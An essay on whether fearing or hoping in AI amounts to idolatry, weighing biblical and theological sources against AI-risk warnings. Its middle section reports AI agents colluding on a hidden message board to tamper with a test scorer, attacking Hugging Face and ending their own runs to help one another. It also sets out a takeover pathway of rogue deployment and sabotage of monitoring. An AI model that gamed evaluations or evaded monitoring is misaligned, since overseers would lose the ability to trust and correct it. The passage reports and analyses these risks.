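# Whether it is idolatrous to ascribe godlike power to AI, in fear or in hope

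## What the charge says and what it is about

Some religious writers hold that people who expect artificial intelligence to wipe out humanity and people who expect it to rescue humanity are both committing idolatry, because both treat a manufactured thing as if it had the power of God. Idolatry here means giving a created thing the worship, trust or fear that belong to God alone. We can call this the two-sided charge. Other believers reply with what we can call the complacency objection, which is that fear of AI may just be fear of something dangerous, and a congregation that learns to think of that fear as a sin will take less care.

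Two evangelical pieces from September 2026 show the disagreement. Alan Safahi, who builds AI software for churches, wrote *Neither Fear Nor Worship* (2026) after a pastor sent him a news clip about a researcher who had quit an AI company with a warning. Safahi replied that the story in which AI destroys us and the story in which it saves us "make the same mistake". He argued that people who see the machine as either a devil or a god stop treating it as something under their authority. Six days later, the magazine Christianity Today published *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, a column by the prominent American evangelical writer Russell Moore (2026). Moore pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares.

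Moore complains about indifference, which critics expect the two-sided charge to produce. But Safahi does not recommend indifference. He grants that nobody fully understands these systems, and he refuses to tell the pastor that the risk is overblown.

### The two arguments

Writers seldom set the charge out in steps, but it has roughly this form:

1. Only God has ultimate power over what becomes of humanity.
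2. People who expect AI to destroy humanity, and people who expect AI to save it, credit AI with that power.
3. To credit a created thing with what belongs to God alone is idolatry.
4. Both expectations are therefore idolatrous.

Joseph Mattera defends the opening premise in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026). Mattera writes that no company, government or AI has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. Later, Mattera moves from who has the right to end humanity to what can happen, arguing that the Bible's story ends with Christ victorious, so it does not end with machines exterminating us. These are different claims, since a murderer can kill people without having the right to. Mattera allows that humans can cause enormous devastation, for example with nuclear weapons. The argument therefore excludes what AI researchers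 call an existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but leaves room for a catastrophic risk, meaning death or damage on a vast scale that humanity would survive.

The premise about idolatry rests on the biblical ban on worshipping things people have made. Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects the ban, though it is less clear whether it covers fear.

Most of the trouble is in premise 2, which is a claim about what other people think. Safahi supports it by pointing to behaviour. The frightened leader freezes and leaves the decisions to whoever is not afraid, while the dazzled leader hands them to the machine. But in Christian teaching a devil is a creature and far from almighty, so even on Safahi's own description, the fearful do not quite credit AI with the power of God. They think we may lose control of it, and whether we may is at least partly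 a question of fact.

The religion scholar James McGrath makes a narrower version of the charge, which applies to people who worship AI but not to those who fear it. His big concern in Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) is that humans will treat the work of their hands as divine. He considers a machine rebellion the lesser worry.

The complacency objection goes like this:

1. A thing need not be a god to kill a great many people, or even all of them.
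2. So a person can fear that AI will do this without crediting it with anything that belongs to God.
3. Believers who hear that the fear is idolatrous get a religious reason to drop it, and to drop the precautions that go with it.
4. If the danger is real, fewer precautions make it worse.
5. The charge can therefore do harm.

The first complaint here is that the charge is false of many people who fear AI. The second is that it does damage, which it could do even if it were true. Someone might accept that much AI talk is idolatrous and still think it unwise to preach on the subject without mentioning the danger.

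The claim about damage needs evidence about actual believers, and believers who are at ease about AI are easy enough to find. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* considers the possibility that AI will help make the speaking image of the beast in the Book of Revelation, and tells readers not to fear even then, because God is still in control. An older article, Christ and Pop Culture's *Will Humanity Face Extinction?*, admits to not getting worked up about AI because Christ will surely return before anything so bad can happen. It then asks whether such confidence looks callous to outsiders.

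Both writers draw their calm from providence, which is God's care for and government of the world, and from eschatology, the teaching about the end of history. They are decent evidence that theology can quiet the fear of AI, but weak evidence that calling the fear idolatrous does, because that accusation isn't what calmed them. A contributor to the British magazine Premier Christianity objects to reassurance from any source. The contributor finds the thought that AI will never take over from humans "over-complacent", since some 350 experts have warned of extinction, and adds that Christians may well worship a God who is capable of letting humanity destroy itself.

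That expert warning is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. CARE, a British Christian charity, quotes it in full when asking how Christians should respond. The sentence lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both comparisons support the objectors' case, because people can fear a pandemic or a nuclear war without thinking it is divine.

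### What safety researchers fear

The argument depends mostly on three terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some religious writers use a higher threshold. *When AI Promises Salvation, Christians Should Pay Attention* (Darrouzet, 2026) describes an intelligence that would vastly surpass all of humanity combined, though even that would be finite. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer correct it or switch it off.

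Misalignment does not require malice or any wish to rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Christ and Pop Culture from a magazine profile, compares an AI to a hurricane, "something strong, but indifferent". An AI whose goal is to win at chess will be ruthless, but only on the chessboard. If a far more capable system has a goal in the physical world, its makers have to be very specific about what they want. Another researcher in the same profile imagines a superintelligence that tears up the Earth to build solar panels, with no more regard for us than a builder has for an ant colony. People have worshipped storms, but taking precautions against a powerful, indifferent force is not worship.

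A real case of misalignment occurred in July 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing their hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out in August, after two people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary under the same title, the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reported that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat between July 7 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents deliberately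 ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

In September, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and declared that the people building AI systems believe the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI was now speeding up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm would do (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet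 (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown, as did Elon Musk. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* found Christian scientists divided over how seriously to take the talk of extinction.

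Humanity would survive a botnet, however much damage it did. Getting from there to human extinction would take more steps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes some of them in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Platformer. Agents set up a covert "rogue deployment", keeping themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They bring newer and more capable models into the swarm, try to make sure those models share its interests, and undermine the security and monitoring systems that might expose them. Cotra thinks it plausible that this could escalate into a takeover, and expected that the most advanced agents could probably pull off the rogue deployment within six months.

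Conspirators have done most of these things in human institutions, more slowly. The plan requires access, secrecy and inattentive guards, so better guards can defeat it. Whether someone proposes safeguards such as embedded evaluators seems a fair test of whether they think AI all-powerful, because no safeguard could restrain an omnipotent being. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He had already complained in January that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", while insisting that real danger was closer than before (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

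Defenders of the charge can reply that some people believe humans will be powerless against a superintelligence once it exists. On this view, safeguards matter only before it arrives, and after that AI does have the final say. This is the best case for premise 2, but something can be irresistible to us and still be far from almighty. An asteroid is an example. Scientists told the US Senate some years ago that without a few years' warning nobody could stop one on a collision course with Earth, and that one a kilometre wide would probably end civilisation. An astronomer can fear such an asteroid without treating it as a god.

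The September warnings also don't fit well with Safahi's description of the frightened leader who freezes. Coxon resigned in public and Amodei drew up a plan. One could doubt the motives behind the warnings, since Amodei runs a company that sells the technology and Trent regards existential risk as marketing for Anthropic, but neither Coxon nor Amodei froze. The description may still fit some churchgoers.

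### The matching hopes

The same people often hold both the hopes and the fears. Amodei opens his September essay by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance, and he mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A writer for the American evangelical network The Gospel Coalition recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined the prices of housing, food, clothing and education halving every two years. Musk, in Darrouzet's account, expects unlimited clean energy and goods that cost almost nothing. The most extreme hope is to overcome death, which Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, lists among the beliefs now current in parts of Silicon Valley.

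The charge fits some of these better than others. Hospitals already try to cure disease, and few Christians consider penicillin an idol. Cheap housing is an economic forecast, though perhaps an implausible one. The charge fits the hope for an end to death better, because Christians expect that from God, through resurrection, and a person who looks to a machine for it has fairly literally put the machine in God's place. So the charge is stronger against the grandest hopes than against the fears.

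Some transhumanists, who want technology to carry us past our biological limits, make a forecast that involves both sides of the charge, fear and hope. According to Patheos' *AI Warning*, their vision includes extinction for us and utopia for our successors.

The Gospel Coalition's writer sorts the forecasters into doomers, boomers and scoffers. The doomers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. The scoffers include Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The two-sided charge is against doomers and boomers, so a listener could easily think it supports the scoffers. Safahi takes care to prevent that, but a preacher with less time or less interest in the technology might not. That misunderstanding is probably the most likely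 way for the charge to do the harm its critics fear.

### Which believers are arguing

Most of the published debate is Christian, and much of it comes from evangelicals in the United States and Britain. The worry has reached congregations too. For *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) interviewed a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who has heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else in roughly 50 years of preaching. Catholics have also written on the subject, including the priest Peter Wyg, whose *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* comes from research into how the Church could help protect humanity's future. Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* cites Greek and Russian Orthodox patriarchs, the Vatican and the Southern Baptists as wanting moral and spiritual principles to guide AI. Judaism and Islam forbid idolatry at least as strictly as Christianity does, but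 Jewish and Muslim writers have published much less on this question.

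## When scripture and doctrine count fear as worship

The biblical ban on idols plainly covers bowing down to a statue. It less obviously covers being afraid of something, since people can fear a thing without honoring it. But "fear" in the Bible often means reverence. In the chapter that includes Bible Hub's *Jeremiah 10:5*, Jeremiah asks God, "Who would not fear You, O King of the nations?" and adds that such fear is God's due. If people owe God fear, they can also give it to something else, as they can with love or trust.

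### Jeremiah's scarecrow

Jeremiah, who prophesied in Judah around 600 BCE, begins that chapter by mocking idols. In the translation on SermonCentral's *Jeremiah 10:1-5*, people cut down a tree, a craftsman shapes it, and they cover it with silver and gold and nail it in place so it won't totter. Like a scarecrow in a cucumber field, the idol can't speak, and people have to carry it because it can't walk. Jeremiah tells his listeners not to fear idols, because they can do neither harm nor good.

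His reason, then, is that idols are inert. A later writer borrowed the scarecrow, in Bible Gateway's *Letter of Jeremiah 69*, and concluded that nobody should fear the statues, since nothing shows them to be gods. That follows for a statue, which would have to be a god to hurt anyone, but not for a lion, which can hurt people without being one.

In this respect AI is more like the lion. Nobody had to carry the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* observes that AI, unlike the idols of the Psalms, can speak or at least seem to. Jeremiah 10:5 tells people not to fear idols because they can't speak, walk or do harm, so a preacher who uses the verse to tell a congregation not to fear AI ignores the prophet's reason. Jeremiah didn't extend this reassurance to every threat. Later in the same chapter he tells people under siege to pick up their bundles,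 because an army is coming from the north that will leave the cities of Judah desolate, "a haunt of jackals".

Someone defending the two-sided charge may get more help from the second verse of the chapter, where Jeremiah tells Israel not to be terrified by signs in the heavens, as other nations are. Those nations presumably feared an eclipse because of what they thought it foretold, such as the death of a king, and a defender could call forecasts of AI doom the modern version of such omens. The comparison is fair only if the forecasts are as baseless as the omens were, and what AI agents did in July is at least some evidence about what more capable agents might do.

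### Isaiah and a real army

Isaiah is much more useful to the defender, because the people he told not to be afraid faced advancing armies. In the passage quoted in *Matthew Henry's Commentary on Isaiah 8:11-13*, God warns the prophet not to share his people's fear ("do not fear what it fears, or be in dread") and to let God be his fear instead.

*Fear or Faith Factor*, by the Old Testament scholar Lim, describes a war between 734 and 732 BCE in which Syria and the northern kingdom of Israel attacked the southern kingdom, Judah, for refusing to join their coalition against the Assyrian empire. Isaiah promised Ahaz, the king of Judah, that both attackers would fall without the king's help. Ahaz didn't believe it and wrote to the king of Assyria asking for rescue, saying "I am your servant and your son". Lim concludes that faith means fearing God alone, rather than fearing nothing, and that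 fear is misplaced faith.

This fits Ahaz well, whose fear of two minor kings drove him to serve a more powerful one. Henry, an English minister of the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, drew the lesson that we should watch for fears that "put us upon crooked courses for our own security". In another extract, *Matthew Henry's Commentary on Isaiah 8:12-13*, he warns those who "make the creature their fear and their hope". His warning, three centuries old, is very nearly the two-sided charge about AI. It also suggests that the charge might fit best if a government became so frightened of a rival's AI that it handed its own defence to a system it couldn't control. Its fear of one machine would then have led it to trust another, much as happened with Ahaz.

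Isaiah recognized Assyria's strength. The biblical scholar Aster (2017), in *Reflections of Empire in Isaiah 1-39*, compares these chapters with the inscriptions and palace art of the Assyrian kings, and argues that Isaiah was answering their propaganda. In one inscription, King Tiglath-pileser III boasts that he swept over his enemies like a flood and considered them ghosts. Isaiah uses the flood image a few verses before the command about fear, in the sequence that *Let the LORD Be Your Fear* sets out, when he predicts that the Assyrian army will pour into Judah and reach up to the neck. Aster points out that the water stops there, so Isaiah's flood, unlike the king's, leaves survivors. In Aster's reading, Ahaz made a political mistake by putting his kingdom at the mercy of a greedy empire, and a theological one by treating Assyria rather than God as the source of power.

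So the defender can answer the objection about inert idols, because people can also idolise something that is able to hurt them. *Alliance with Egypt*, in First Things, finds that Judah did this again, with idolatry at the heart of its attempted treaty with Egypt, a state with an army. Isaiah uses the usual verb for pouring out a drink offering, but what Judah pours is a *massekah*, the Hebrew word for a molten image.

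The answer is a good one, but anyone who preaches from Isaiah 8 has to give up the comforting claim in Jeremiah 10 that idols do no harm. Isaiah forbade the people's fear but also forecast an invasion, so he can't have been forbidding forecasts of catastrophe. A defender might reply that Isaiah's forecast came from God and Amodei's doesn't. That is a reason to trust Amodei less, but a mistaken forecast isn't an act of worship. Isaiah's image of a flood that stops at the neck doesn't settle how bad things can get with AI, because he was speaking of Judah. Whether God would ever permit the extinction of humanity is a separate question about providence.

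### What Luther thought a god was

Martin Luther's two catechisms of 1529 both make fear part of the first commandment. In *Luther’s Small Catechism*, written for households, the whole explanation of "You shall have no other gods" is "We should fear, love, and trust in God above all things." The words "above all things" leave room for smaller fears, such as a child's fear of a dog or a farmer's fear of hail, provided they fear God more.

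In the Large Catechism (online as CCEL's *The First Commandment*), Luther defines a god as whatever we expect all good from and run to in all distress. Trust makes something a god, so an idol doesn't have to be a statue, or even an object of ceremony. His main example is money. A man with plenty of it feels as safe as if he were sitting in Paradise, while a man without it despairs as though he had never heard of God. Luther says people can also make gods of skill, power, favour and honour.

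Those who say people can idolise AI in fear as well as in hope tend to overlook where frightened people turn for help. Luther recalls that under the papacy, people who feared fire turned to St Lawrence, those who dreaded the plague made a vow to St Sebastian, and those with toothache fasted in honour of St Apollonia. He calls all of this an abomination, but the idol in each case is the saint. He doesn't accuse anyone of worshipping fire or toothache, or blame them for wanting to be rid of either. By his test, someone who fears AI and turns to God, and also to their legislator, hasn't made AI their god. They would do so if they looked to AI for rescue, which is the hopeful half of the charge.

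The poor man who despairs is another difficulty for the defender. His despair shows that he has an idol, but the idol is the money he lacks. If someone despairs because they expect AI to end the world, by Luther's reasoning we might suspect that they have made a god of whatever they expect to lose, which might be their career, their children's future or civilisation itself. That could be a serious spiritual problem, but it isn't worship of AI.

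In the *Conclusion of the Ten Commandments*, another chapter of the same catechism, Luther writes that whoever "fears and loves anything else in heaven and upon earth" will keep neither the first commandment nor any other. Taken literally, this would condemn even ordinary caution, such as looking both ways before crossing a road. He clarifies a little later that children should honour their parents for God's sake. They should not fear their parents, or do or omit anything out of love for them, but should look to what God wants done. He seems to object to any fear or love that replaces God's will in deciding how a person acts. This is the best support in Luther for calling a fear of AI idolatrous, and it applies to people who abandon their duties because of that fear.

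Taking precautions is different from fear that counts as worship. In his chapter on the first commandment, Luther says creatures are the "hands, channels, and means" through which God gives everything, as God gives milk through mothers and corn through the earth. He says people should not reject these means, but should use them as a shoemaker uses a needle, awl and thread, and then put them down. A safety test is easy to see as another such tool, and so is an AI system if the people using it can put it down.

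### Two modern accounts

For the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich, idolatry depended on how much something matters to a person, rather than on how powerful they think it is. He used the phrase "ultimate concern" for whatever a person treats as mattering above everything else, and he thought idolatry was what happens when something limited takes that place. Batnitzky (2000), in *Idolatry and Representation*, quotes his definition, in which "something essentially finite is given infinite significance". Tillich's best example was religious nationalism. Nationalists know their country can lose a war, so they don't believe it is omnipotent, but Tillich would still call them idolaters because they treat the nation as a supreme value.

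If Tillich is right, the two-sided charge doesn't need its second premise, that both camps credit AI with God's power. A person could have modest views about what AI can do and still make an idol of it. But the definition is also very broad. Parents may give their children something close to infinite significance, and a campaigner against AI risk may do the same with human survival. Batnitzky complains that it is too easy to say that finite things shouldn't get infinite significance, because if that were enough to avoid idolatry, idolatry would not be much of a problem.

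*Idolatry* (1992), by the philosophers Halbertal and Margalit, traces the idea's history, mostly in Jewish thought, and finds that it has meant several different things. In the Hebrew Bible, idolatry is chiefly betrayal. The Muslim college journal Renovatio explains that this tradition likened it to adultery, an offence against a jealous God to whom Israel owed loyalty. An unfaithful husband needn't think his lover is more powerful than his wife. On this view, Ahaz's offence was calling himself another king's servant and son, whatever he thought about the size of the Assyrian army.

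Medieval philosophers, above all Maimonides, sought a correct idea of God, free of human features. *Idolatry After Idols* (2018), from the Theopolis Institute, quotes Halbertal and Margalit's summary that these thinkers saw error as the crux of idolatry. An idolater in this sense has a false belief about what God is. Someone who thinks AI could overpower God would be an idolater, but someone who thinks it could overpower the United States would not, because that belief isn't about God.

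Tillich uses "idolatry" in a third, more recent sense, to mean treating any relative value as absolute. Halbertal and Margalit call this "extension", because it stretches the word to cover anything people might value above all else. Batnitzky reports their concern that if every candidate for the absolute is suspect, then God is suspect too, and the opposite of idolatry is having no absolutes. Few preachers who call AI an idol would accept that conclusion. Halbertal and Margalit decline to say what idolatry essentially is, because the concept is too diverse. Since the word can refer to different offences, anyone who calls AI an idol ought to say which one they mean.

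### Four meanings of godlike power

"Godlike power" has the same trouble. People who use the phrase about AI may mean any of four things.

- **Unlimited power.** Nothing could stop AI, and that includes God.
- **Very great power.** AI could kill everyone, or cure nearly every disease, but it has limits.
- **A claim on one's whole life.** A person arranges everything else around AI, and obeys it or relies on it before anything else.
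- **Inevitability.** AI itself fixes how history turns out, and nothing that people or God might do will change it.

It is easy to confuse very great power with unlimited power when discussing superintelligence. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, compares the traditional attributes of God with those of a future superintelligence, and matches omnipotence only with "computational supremacy". Uyar writes that such a system could not have unlimited power and could not violate the conservation of mass, but still expects that people might come to treat it as a kind of deity, because it would be so good at so many things that they would stop questioning it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system that has already ended a world war names 100 people to be killed tomorrow for the good of future generations. People who went along with that would have given the machine a claim on their lives and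 consciences even though it was not omnipotent.

*Should Christians Fear AI?* (2026), from the Christian website Practical Apologetics, warns against treating AI as an inevitable fate. It argues that believers who accept that the machine governs the future have in practice abandoned the first commandment. This is partly right, but the religious objection is to giving a created thing final authority over God as well as over us, not to calling an outcome inevitable. A doctor who tells a patient that death is now inevitable hasn't deified the disease, and the prophets announced many disasters that no one was going to avert.

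The table shows which of the four each source would count as idolatrous. Halbertal and Margalit describe other people's views of idolatry, so their rows show what follows from each view.

| Source | Unlimited power | Very great power | Claim on one's whole life | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremiah 10 | Yes | No, though he denies that statues have any | Yes, if fear means reverence | Perhaps, in the signs in the heavens |
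| Isaiah 8 | Yes | No, since he predicts the Assyrian flood | Yes | Yes, because God can bring the nations' plans to nothing |
| Luther's catechisms | Yes | No | Yes, and this is his main concern | Only if despair takes over a person's conduct |
| Tillich | Yes | No | Yes | Only if fate becomes the ultimate concern |
| Halbertal and Margalit, betrayal | Only if loyalty follows | No | Yes | Only if loyalty follows |
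| Halbertal and Margalit, error | Yes | No | Not by itself | Yes, if it binds God |

None of these texts makes it idolatrous to believe that a created thing has very great power, which is what most safety researchers believe about AI.

### Four people

Suppose four churchgoers have been reading about AI. The campaigner puts the chance that it will cause human extinction at 10 percent and spends her evenings lobbying for independent testing of new models. The despairer is certain that AI will kill everyone, and has left his job and stopped seeing his friends. The immortalist expects AI to abolish death, and has rearranged her savings, diet and plans for children so that she will be alive when it does. The quietist accepts the 10 percent figure but does nothing, because he is sure God will prevent extinction.

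None of the sources condemns the campaigner's belief that AI may have very great power. Her lobbying shows that she thinks this power is limited and the outcome is still open. If the campaign crowds out her marriage and her prayers, Tillich would say that she had found an ultimate concern, and Luther might tell her to set the work aside. Even then, her idol would be the campaign or the survival of the species, not AI, which she sees as the threat.

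The charge has real force against the despairer. He treats the outcome as inevitable and lets fear of AI guide his actions in place of God, which seems to be what Luther objected to. He can do this without believing that AI could defeat God, and he may have stopped thinking about God altogether. A sympathetic pastor might still hesitate to call this idolatry. Christian teaching has long treated despair as a separate sin, and we wouldn't usually say that a patient who gives up on life after a terminal diagnosis is worshipping the tumour. The despairer's certainty is also unjustified. It far exceeds the 10 to 20 percent that Hinton gives, and telling the despairer so may be the quickest way to help him.

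The immortalist does worst on these tests. She expects from AI the good that Christians expect from God above all others, and she gives AI a claim on every part of her life. Luther asks where the heart runs in distress, and hers plainly runs to AI. She would also fail Tillich's test and the test of loyalty. She would fail even if the technology worked, and even if her beliefs about AI's power were fairly sober. She might put the chance that it abolishes death at only 10 percent and still live for nothing else.

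None of the four meanings fits the quietist. He doesn't think AI's power is unlimited or disaster inevitable, and AI has no claim on him. The two-sided charge therefore doesn't apply to him, although the complacency objection is about him. His position is also a little confused. If he is sure God will step in, his real estimate of the chance of disaster is close to zero, and the 10 percent must be what he thinks the chance would be if God did not.

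The quietist can find support in scripture. The political theorist Michael Walzer reads the prophets as telling Israel to stand still and leave its defence to God, a policy that Nicholson, writing on a Times of Israel blog, quotes as "Do nothing". But a reviewer in Law & Liberty questions the claim that the prophets taught an "entirely passive reliance on God", and suggests that the Hebrew Bible may leave more space for human initiative and politics. The story of Ahaz partly supports the quietist, since Ahaz was wrong to send for the Assyrians. But when Isaiah told him to ask God for a sign, Ahaz gave a pious reason for declining, that one shouldn't put the Lord to the test, and Lim notes that this too counts as a lack of faith.

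Luther would be impatient with the quietist, because refusing the means God provides does not honour God. Practical Apologetics, which on the whole defends the charge, agrees, quoting the Puritan John Preston: "You must not depend upon God without the use of the means". The quietist's fault is therefore presumption, and perhaps also an error about God, if God has never promised what the quietist is counting on.

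### Forecasts and fear

The campaigner and the quietist start from the same probability estimate and do opposite things with it, so the estimate itself can't be the worship. It is a belief about how likely something is, and holding it requires no loyalty. The person who holds it can raise it after a bad test result and lower it after a good one. Similarly, an insurer estimates the chance that a church will burn down and the church pays the premium, and nobody thinks either of them worships fire.

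A careful defender can concede this and reply, as Practical Apologetics does, that the charge concerns the kind of fear, not the numbers. The essay borrows a Puritan distinction between filial fear, the respectful watchfulness of a child towards a parent, and slavish fear, a terror that comes from unbelief and ends in paralysis. It classes vigilance about AI as filial and says Christians should practise it. Terror that treats AI as a rival ruler of history is slavish, and the essay calls it idolatry. It accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence might escape human control, but replies that such a system would still be a creature under God's government. This version of the charge applies to people who despair over AI but not to those who campaign about its risks, which seems right.

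The defender can also object that a figure of 10 percent appears to assume that engineers, governments and machines will decide the matter without God. The estimate does leave God out, but so do the life expectancy tables that pension funds use, including those run by churches. Leaving God out of a calculation isn't the same as denying that God governs what happens. The objection is stronger against people who treat the estimate as an oracle, repeating it as though it were settled and relying on it instead of thinking for themselves. Some people probably do this, but we can't identify them from the figure alone.

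Judging whether a person's fear has become idolatrous requires knowing what they have stopped doing because of it and where they turn for help. A pastor might know this about someone in despair, but a columnist cannot learn it about a researcher just from the researcher's 10 percent estimate of the risk.

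## How pastors, theologians and columnists make the charge

Most writers who see something religious in talk about AI see it in both the forecasts of doom and the promises of paradise. But they usually reserve the charge of idolatry for the people making the promises. They tend to rebuke the fearful more mildly, and several think the fearful are partly right.

The writers also reason in different ways, so an objection that defeats one argument may not apply to the others. Some argue that God governs history, so no machine can determine how it ends. Others suspect that talk of AI's immense power, whether gloomy or cheerful, draws attention away from the companies that build and profit from it. Safahi thinks that people who fear AI and people who adore it both stop using their own judgment.

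### God's rule over history

The plainest appeal to God's rule is in *Image and Artifact*, one blogger's draft of a statement in 24 articles. One article denies that anyone may give a machine "the trust, the devotion, the fear, or the hope that belong to God". The statement's paired affirmations and denials copy the form of the Chicago statements on the Bible, which an evangelical council produced between 1978 and 1986. The blogger introduced the draft in Theologia et Vita's *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026) and asked readers to send corrections.

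The argument starts from the belief that only God makes things out of nothing. A machine is made by a creature, so it stands "at two removes from the Creator". God also governs the rise and use of every technology, so no impersonal technological force rules history, and people are not mere subjects of the machines they have made. Anyone who fears a machine as though it ruled history has therefore given it God's place. The author adds that the machine can't become a god, though people may treat it as one.

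The author acknowledges that none of this shows what a machine can do, and declines to prophesy about what engineers will achieve. The article on idolatry forbids only the fear that belongs to God, so we may still fear a dangerous machine in the ordinary way. But the last article denies, without that qualification, that "fear or fascination is a fitting posture for the church". A reader who remembered only the last article might conclude that any worry about AI was a failing. The step from rejecting one kind of fear to rejecting all fear must be even easier to take in a sermon than in a document modelled on confessions of faith.

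Another writer at The Gospel Coalition concedes that AI's output may already exceed any individual's in several measurable ways, but replies that "capability isn't the same as nature". AI has no consciousness, no moral agency and no share in the image of God. These are good reasons not to worship it, but they don't make it safe, since a virus also lacks all three and can still be dangerous.

People who defend the charge can find better support in Patheos' *The Divine Attributes of Artificial Intelligence*. It quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought that the first machine far cleverer than us would be the last invention we ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The blogger concludes that our fate would "entirely hang on the AI's values". A believer can reasonably object to "entirely", which leaves no role for God or anyone else. But Good's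 proviso doesn't treat the machine as godlike, since nobody would talk of controlling a god.

In *The Silicon Calf* (Christianity Today, 2025), A. G. Elrod, who teaches English and AI ethics in the Netherlands, starts with the first commandment and the story of the golden calf. In Elrod's telling, Moses stayed up Mount Sinai so long that the Israelites could no longer stand the uncertainty. They asked his brother Aaron for a god who would go before them, and chose an idol they could see over a God they couldn't control. Elrod thinks people pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, because they too want something tangible to deliver them from uncertainty.

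Elrod says that both extremes, doom and utopia, have an "almost-theological texture" and rest on a kind of faith, but treats only the hope of AGI as a golden calf. All the evidence comes from enthusiasts: Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who expects AI to become "Super Wisdom"; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects it to cure all diseases; and Altman, who speaks of a "glorious future". Some of this evidence is weak, since Elrod would happily accept a cancer treatment that AGI had helped to find.

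The image of the calf wouldn't suit people who fear AI in any case. The Israelites wanted the calf because it was reliable and under their control, whereas safety researchers are afraid that nobody will control AI. Someone worried about that is hardly using AI to escape uncertainty. One could argue that people who are sure of doom find a grim certainty in it, but Elrod doesn't make that argument.

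### The people who build it and profit from it

Russell Johnson, who helps run the undergraduate religious studies programme at the University of Chicago Divinity School, thinks warnings of AI doom work as advertising. The summary at the top of his article, *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026), calls them "a faith in technology disguised as fear of it".

In the version that Religion News Service carried, Johnson begins with the people giving the warnings, quoting *The AI Con*, a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Johnson argues that many people who warn about AI have built careers on developing it. Their warnings make the technology look powerful and inevitable, much as anti-war films can make war look noble. This impresses investors and leads developers to conclude that they are the right people to build it and must do so first. It also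 draws public attention away from what AI is already doing to jobs, the environment and the spread of information. Johnson's best example is a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+ in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in several different ways.

Johnson also sees a likeness to Christians who enjoy predicting the end of the world. They find the prospect reassuring because they are on the side of the one who will bring it about. That may be true of some AI executives, but not of Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic.

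A more general weakness of the argument is that a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, for example, but burglaries do happen. Bender and Hanna accept that some of those who sign warnings are sincerely concerned. Johnson, following the science writer Adam Becker, replies that even sincere warnings help the industry. But at least some of their effects work against the industry, since the same warnings have led to proposals to slow it down.

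One of Johnson's comparisons helps the people he is criticising. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI, and Johnson likens its co-author to the prophet Jonah, because predicting people's destruction "only makes them more devoted". But in the Book of Jonah the people of Nineveh believe the warning, change their ways and survive, which is the kind of result campaigners against AI risk want.

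McGrath also focuses on people, tracing both the idolatry and the danger to them. His first September essay for Patheos was about humans worshipping what they have made. A week later, on the day Amodei called for a slowdown, McGrath published *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026) under the banner "This Is Not Skynet", a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. He thinks the real threat has to do with "the Humans Holding the Keys".

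Colton Bernasol's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, in The Christian Century, is aimed more narrowly at the optimists. Bernasol attended a lecture on AI's promise at an East Coast seminary, where the chatbot broke down after picking up its own audio from the room's speakers. While the lecturer tried to fix it, someone in the audience said that AI would let everybody become a manager. Bernasol heard in this an "intimate fusion of religion, technology, and capitalism", and argues that we are being asked to sacrifice workers to it, among other things.

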